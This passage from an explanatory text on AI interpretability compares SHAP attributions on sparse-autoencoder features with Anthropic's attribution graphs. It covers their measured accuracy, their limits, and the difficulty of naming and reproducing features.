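SHAP values for single sentences avoid the averaging problem. When the researchers removed active features from individual sentences, these values predicted direction, but only weakly, with average correlations of 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural classifier.

They also repeated the main test on ten random draws of 20 features, and no result remained significant after correction across all the draws. But the average correlations for the logistic regression were similar to those in the table (0.26 for the size of SHAP values and 0.32 for the direction of coefficients), so the draws were probably too small to give significant results.

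In another test, the researchers made edits with a known effect. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from random ones with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also matter. Most features are usually inactive, so a feature that switches off ends up close to its average and gets a small SHAP value.

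The SHAP values for the logistic regression are exact, so errors in explaining that classifier cannot have caused the weak correlations. More likely, the classifier and GPT-2 use the features differently. The measure is also imperfect, since the difference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for only 70 to 77 percent of the edits.

### Attribution graphs

One can avoid relying on a separate classifier by tracing the model's own calculation from feature to feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, becomes active if the sum is above a threshold, and can add to the output of every later MLP layer.

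Attention and normalisation still make features interact. For a given prompt, the researchers therefore fix the divisors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values the model actually used. They also add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong, so that the final scores match exactly. The input to each feature, before its threshold, is then a sum:

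input to feature t = sum of (activity of source s × weight from s to t)

The contributions come from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the corrections. Each contribution is a coefficient times a value, as in the loan model. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer.

The worksheet network also becomes linear if we fix which of its units are on, but its coefficients then differ from case to case.

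For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. The researchers checked this by reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then output 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

They also measured how much of the model the features capture:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
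| Same most likely next token when features replace every MLP, in a small 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |
| Average reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Average reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of the input to important parts of one example graph that does not come from corrections | 0.80 |
| Share of influence in the same graph that runs from prompt to answer without passing through a correction | 0.61 |
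| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |

The corrections guarantee the exact match for a single prompt, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody can interpret the corrections, and in one disguised request for malware they made up almost everything on the prompt's tokens. When the researchers changed something in both the original model and its linear version, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over more layers.

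Fixing the attention patterns can also leave out the part that needs explaining. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it follows "Aunt". In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend checking how well the method works on the model and task in question before drawing strong conclusions from a graph.

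### Names and coefficients

These sums have the same arithmetic as a logistic regression, but their terms are harder to interpret. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) require an interpretable model and its user to agree on what each concept means. Unlike a column of blood pressure readings, a feature has no name until a researcher gives it one after studying examples, and that name can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

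Features can also be narrower than the concepts people want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. They often group related features by hand for this reason.

The list of features is not unique either. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features, although common features with clear meanings tend to return. Several sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Similarly, different additive models can fit the same data with different curves, but with sparse autoencoders the set of inputs changes too.

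Even if every feature were named perfectly, an attribution graph would describe only one prompt. The loan model's coefficients apply to every applicant, but a new prompt changes the attention patterns and divisors, and with them the weights between features. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated weights that do not depend on the prompt. Many of the largest were hard to interpret, partly because they can connect features that are never active together. The weights were easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at features involved in adding two numbers below 100, a task small enough to check on all 10,000 possible prompts.
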